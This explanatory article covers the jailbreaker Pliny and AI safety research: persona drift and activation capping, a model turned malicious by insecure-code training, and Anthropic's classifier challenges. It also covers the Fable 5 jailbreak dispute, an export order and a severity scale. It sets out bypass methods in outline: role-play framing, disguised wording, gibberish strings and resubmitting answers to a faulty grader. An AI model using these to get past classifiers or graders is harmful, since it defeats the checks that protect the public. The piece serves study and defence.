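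A model can move away from its assistant persona without becoming dangerous. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked it a harmful question, its distance from the assistant persona correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers close to the assistant persona were very rarely harmful.

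The researchers also built a defence, which they call activation capping. At selected layers of the model, they replace the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation h lies towards the assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. The formula changes the activation only when this value is below τ, in which case it raises the value to τ. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. About two in five of the harmful answers remained, so either the cap was too loose or part of the problem has another cause.

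Writing style can also change how a model treats a text, an effect that the researchers whose experiment Willison reported call "role confusion".

### Is there a truer self underneath?

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, combine these findings into what they call the persona selection model. Under this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say the idea isn't new and credit janus and Shanahan, among others.

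Their best evidence is that training on a narrow task can have surprisingly wide effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain if the model only learned a coding habit. It makes sense if training also changes the assistant's character, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions.

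This gives some support to the complaint by Pliny and the whisperers that safety training affects far more than the answers it targets. Marks and colleagues warn that training an assistant to deny having emotions could backfire, because the model may learn to play a character who has emotions and lies about them. That is a reason to choose the training carefully, but it doesn't show that an untrained character would be more genuine.

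It is unclear what, if anything, lies behind the persona. One possibility, which Marks and colleagues call the "shoggoth" view after a tentacled monster from fiction, is that the model has alien goals of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. Sameer Singh's pleasant mask is a similar image. At the other extreme, the model could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose among personas to serve a goal that none of them has.

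The evidence doesn't settle the question, but it counts somewhat against the idea that a jailbreak frees a hidden self. When a request for a poem about cats was sent to Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a programming file, and no other personality appeared.

A second experiment suggests that the assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as the user. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to complete the user's words rather than reply as the assistant. In its completions, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model consistently favoured the tasks the assistant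 prefers, whereas the base model typically gave the two results about equal odds. If there is a self behind this persona, it seems to share the assistant's dislike of harmful work.

Moving a model away from the assistant persona also doesn't reveal the same character each time. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen tended to take on human identities. As an economist it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it called itself Alex Carter. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on both kinds about equally. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose. A jailbroken chatbot that talks like a freed oracle may therefore be playing another familiar character.

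Shanahan and colleagues reject the idea of a hidden self, writing that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the base model. They argue that jailbreaks show a model can support unpleasant characters but don't expose an entity with its own agenda. Their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how far it applies after later training. The coin experiment gives some reason for that caution, but it doesn't support Pliny's view.

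Users can also wrongly think they have removed the persona. A chatbot that appears to have returned to its base model may be the assistant imitating one. A simple check is to ask it many times for a surname or a random number. Assistant training usually makes such answers repetitive, so a convincing return to the base model should make them more varied as well as making the prose stranger.

### Jailbreaks that the persona view explains poorly

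A classifier is a separate system with no assistant persona to change. Giving the chatbot a new character may get it to write a forbidden answer, but the classifier can still block that answer. According to Bansal, Anthropic gave roughly this account of Pliny's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, saying that the method got the model to continue the conversation but did not get past the core classifiers. If Anthropic is right, the persona view explains why the method affected the model but not the classifiers. Getting dangerous material past a classifier is a different problem, because the attacker has to make it misclassify the text.

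Some attacks on refusal training don't look like changes of character either. Researchers have used automated searches to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model sees the assistant as more willing to help someone who types gibberish. They suggest that the string causes a malfunction in the underlying model, much as getting a novelist drunk might spoil their portrayal of a character. Pliny's prompts mix roles and fiction with odd formatting, so both explanations may apply to them, and a screenshot of a successful jailbreak can't show which one made the model comply.

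### Traces of Pliny in later models

Pliny claims that training against L1B3RT4S embeds their signature in later models, which Pliny calls a "latent space ghost". The claim is based on the reported WhatsApp messages. The Latent Space episode notes repeat it as fact, but neither the notes nor the interview describes a test of it.

The general idea is plausible. L1B3RT4S is public and popular, so developers could easily have included it in their training data. Models can also learn how to behave from descriptions alone. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. They also report that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of current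 ones.

A model can even reproduce a particular document from its training. Willison describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a text that was not in its system prompt and appeared to come from its training. This is a useful parallel for Pliny's claim, but Weiss had to draw the text out deliberately, while Pliny says that their signature appears without anyone asking for it. That would require the model to have a much stronger tendency to reproduce the text.

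Pliny's explanation also treats two kinds of training as one. If a developer includes L1B3RT4S in the text that a base model learns to continue, the model may learn to produce the signature. If the developer instead uses the prompts as examples of requests to refuse, the model mainly learns how to respond to them, which should make the signature a warning sign. Pliny's experience in Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge suggests that it does. They had to modify an old template because, they said, the company had "trained pretty heavily against that one".

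The signature could have reached WhatsApp without training. A chatbot with a search tool might have found it online, as Qwen 2.5-Max apparently found the text Pliny had planted there, and a search doesn't change the model's weights.

A researcher could test the claim by taking open-weight models from before and after the publication of L1B3RT4S, disconnecting them from the internet, and measuring how likely each is to complete the signature from its first few characters. Equally ornate, unpublished strings would serve as a control. If only the later models were more likely to complete Pliny's signature than the control strings, that would be good evidence that they had learned it in training. Supporting the WhatsApp story would also require the signature to appear in ordinary conversations where nobody had typed any part of it.

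## How have companies, researchers and governments responded?

### An open challenge and a closed account

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new classifiers that checked both requests and answers. It called them Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a "constitution" of written rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

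Anthropic had already put a prototype through a private contest. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it for a prize of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The lighter version added 23.7% to computing costs, and in a sample of 5,000 conversations Anthropic found no statistically significant rise in refusals of harmless requests.

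The public challenge consisted of eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. A Claude model graded the answers automatically, comparing each with one from a model without safeguards to determine whether it contained enough detail to count as harmful.

Pliny joined the challenge after people on Twitter urged them to. They told Latent Space that a modified version of an old template got them through about four levels before the interface stopped showing new questions. Pliny resubmitted their last answer and the grader kept accepting it, so they reached the final message without beating the challenge. They said they explained the fault on Twitter and posted a video of it. VentureBeat reported that the fault had also let other participants advance without jailbreaking the model.

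Anthropic fixed the fault, said its servers had recorded no winner yet, and invited people to keep trying. Pliny, who had to start again from the first question, asked what they would get out of it and whether Anthropic would publish the attacks it was collecting for free. On 5 February the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not agree to publish the data, and Pliny did not return to the challenge.

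Pliny also argued with Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who wanted the same jailbreak to work on all eight levels. Anthropic probably hadn't changed the rule, since VentureBeat had described it on the day the challenge opened and the private contest had used it too, but one of the podcast's hosts said it felt like moving the goalposts. Pliny's objection that nobody could say what counted as "one jailbreak" was stronger. Anthropic later called one winning entry "borderline" because the participant had fed in parts of an answer and reworked the prompt for several questions.

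Willison disliked the rule for another reason. He thought that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. That is true if a single answer is dangerous. But if an attacker has to complete several steps, a technique that works for all of them is much more useful, so Anthropic treats breadth as part of a jailbreak's severity.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours in total, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person, which a government or a large criminal group could easily fund.

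Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody making a weapon would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who kept triggering them. These are fair points, so the result is weak evidence of how long the same classifiers would have lasted in a product Anthropic was monitoring.

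Pliny complained that the grader made many mistakes, both passing and failing submissions wrongly, and compared it to an arcade game with a broken sensor. Anthropic's review found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if Anthropic had rerun the grader with some improvements. But a rerun mainly catches accidental failures, such as the grader refusing to grade. It would miss any error that the grader makes every time, so the low figure doesn't refute Pliny's complaint.

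The successful entrants often disguised their wording or set up a role-play. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The earlier system examined answers in isolation, so an answer in disguised language could look harmless. The newer design also uses much less compute and refuses fewer requests. Anthropic evidently learned from attacks on its classifiers, which supports Pliny's view that the data was valuable.

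Anthropic (2025) restricted its next contest, which ran until 18 May 2025, to invited participants, saying this would let it respond to submissions promptly. OpenAI has also run a closed programme. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises it for admitting only approved researchers and making them sign a secrecy agreement for a chance to win $25,000 with a universal jailbreak on five biology questions. Pliny's protest doesn't seem to have led either company to make its data more open.

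Companies can also ban jailbreakers. OpenAI closed Pliny's account in April 2025 and later restored it. A ban interrupts someone who needs the model to commit a crime, but it does much less against someone who publishes prompts, because others can keep using them.

### Did Pliny jailbreak Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave selected cyber defenders Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak before the release, although the UK's AI Security Institute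 had made some progress towards one.

Pliny announced a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 on 10 June. They said they had used several AI agents together to get useful material on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Pliny had bypassed only the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, and not the separate classifiers. Anthropic also examined the examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It then reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

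An outsider can't easily check this, because of the switch to Opus 4.8. Somebody may ask Fable 5 a forbidden question, get an answer from Opus 4.8 and post it as Fable 5's, perhaps honestly if they overlooked the notice. Readers won't see the notice either if the screenshot leaves it out. The post would then show only what Opus 4.8 would answer, not how well the stronger model is protected. Pliny also uses several agents, so another model could have written part of the text. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were dealing with, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

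Anthropic had made matters worse with another restriction. When people used Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, it made its answers less effective without telling them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later apologised and made the restriction visible. None of Pliny's reported topics fell under it, but the episode gave outsiders less reason to assume they would always know when Anthropic was interfering with an answer.

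Anthropic is best placed to know where Pliny's outputs came from, because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. But it also has an obvious interest in the answer, and the reply SecurityWeek reported did not identify which screenshots came from another model. Pliny could have made the claim easier to check by publishing complete conversations, including any notices.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny told Latent Space that jailbreaking means getting around anything that stops users from getting the output they want, including system prompts. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the term for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with, for example, a biological weapon. Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined jailbreaks more broadly, as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and counted training the model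 to refuse among those safeguards. It also described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor, without naming Pliny. By this broader definition, Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable 5, though there is no good public evidence that they got dangerous help from it.

### The export order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

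Anthropic and CyberScoop both attribute the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Pliny's announcement came two days before the order and covered chemistry and explosives as well as hacking, but there is no public evidence that it played any part in the government's decision.

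The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company warned that if the government treated every such finding as grounds for a recall, companies would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear procedures and a technical basis.

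Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report, and she told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, presented the order as temporary, writing in a post that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general release (reproduced in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*).

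Anthropic had said from the start that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that all eight models it named, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers almost nothing new. It doesn't fully settle whether the technique would also have worked on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve, which may have worried officials. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but the comparison covered only the flaws Amazon had found.

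The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. By Anthropic's account, the technique had only given access to routine defensive work, so the classifier is easier to understand as a way to get the order lifted than as a response to a serious threat.

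More broadly, the company also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers consider both extraordinarily strong, so it is harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

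### Why a bypass can be harmless

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work, such as developing exploits, which has legitimate professional uses but also helps attackers. It would like to allow low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign tasks, such as debugging. Because Fable 5 has a wide safety margin, the classifiers still block much of the work Anthropic would like to allow.

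A jailbreak can get a request past the classifier but unblock only work inside this margin, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique is of this kind. Whether a bypass counts as minor therefore depends on where the company has drawn the line between low-risk and high-risk work. Publishing the categories lets outsiders compare a reported output with them.

But the line is hard to apply to software flaws. Anthropic treats the search for a flaw as high-risk if the flaw would be hard for other widely available models to find, and as low-risk if it would be easy. When a user asks Fable 5 to examine some code, nobody may yet know what flaws the code contains or how hard they are to find, so the classifier has to estimate the risk from the request. A wide margin is one way to handle that uncertainty.

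### Grading a jailbreak

After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to grade jailbreaks. Its draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from level 0 ("Informational") through low, medium and high to level 4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on capability gain (Anthropic's term for uplift), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then adding up the scores. Anthropic may raise the resulting level, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

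Suppose somebody posts a prompt on X that works on the first attempt and gets a leading model to help with many kinds of hacking. The jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability because anyone can copy the prompt, and it also scores high on ease of weaponization and breadth. But if the model's help is no better than what a weaker public model gives without a jailbreak, the capability gain is zero. Scoring then stops, and the jailbreak is rated level 0 however many people share it.

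If the same prompt works on a newer model that can find flaws no other tool can, the capability gain is no longer zero. The other three scores then count, and the rating is worse because the prompt is already public. A jailbreak that is harmless when published may become harmful later if developers leave the weakness in place.

This scale is a sensible way to separate embarrassing jailbreaks from dangerous ones, but it depends on scoring capability gain accurately. To do that, an assessor has to know what other models can do and judge whether an output would help an expert. A company grading a jailbreak of its own product has a reason to score it low, so the scale will be more convincing if outsiders do some of the grading.

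The scale also covers only cyber misuse, so it does not apply to the drug recipes, explosives instructions and obscene songs that make up much of what Pliny posts.

For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, the company promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Its reporting programme for Fable 5 runs on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to handle reports of security flaws. Participants can submit whatever they have found, rather than having to get the model to answer a set of questions chosen by Anthropic, as in the 2025 challenge.

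### Public service or hazard?

Security specialists disagree about how much Pliny's jailbreaks matter. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, treated the Fable 5 claim as a plain failure of the model's restrictions. Matthias Urlichs, a reader who commented on Schneier on Security, thought it meant little, because Pliny had apparently needed many tricks and experience that most users don't have. This is a good argument about jailbreaks that only Pliny can perform, but it doesn't apply once Pliny publishes a template that others can simply paste in.

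Anthropic thanked the participants in its 2025 challenge and called their efforts invaluable for improving AI safety, which gives some support to those who see the work as a service. But one of Latent Space's hosts, who was friendly to Pliny throughout, said that jailbreaks are much more useful to adversaries than to people posting for fun. Both views can be right, since developers and criminals can learn from the same prompt.

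The effect of sharing a jailbreak depends heavily on whether the company or the public gets it first. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. But responsible disclosure means telling the affected company before the public, and Pliny posted the GPT-4o prompt within hours of the model's release. The usual argument for disclosure therefore supports Pliny's search for flaws more than their decision to post them. Advance notice hardly matters for a prompt that produces rude lyrics, but a few weeks could matter a great deal for one that gives real help with an attack. Anthropic, for example, had a classifier running against Amazon's technique less than three weeks after the order.
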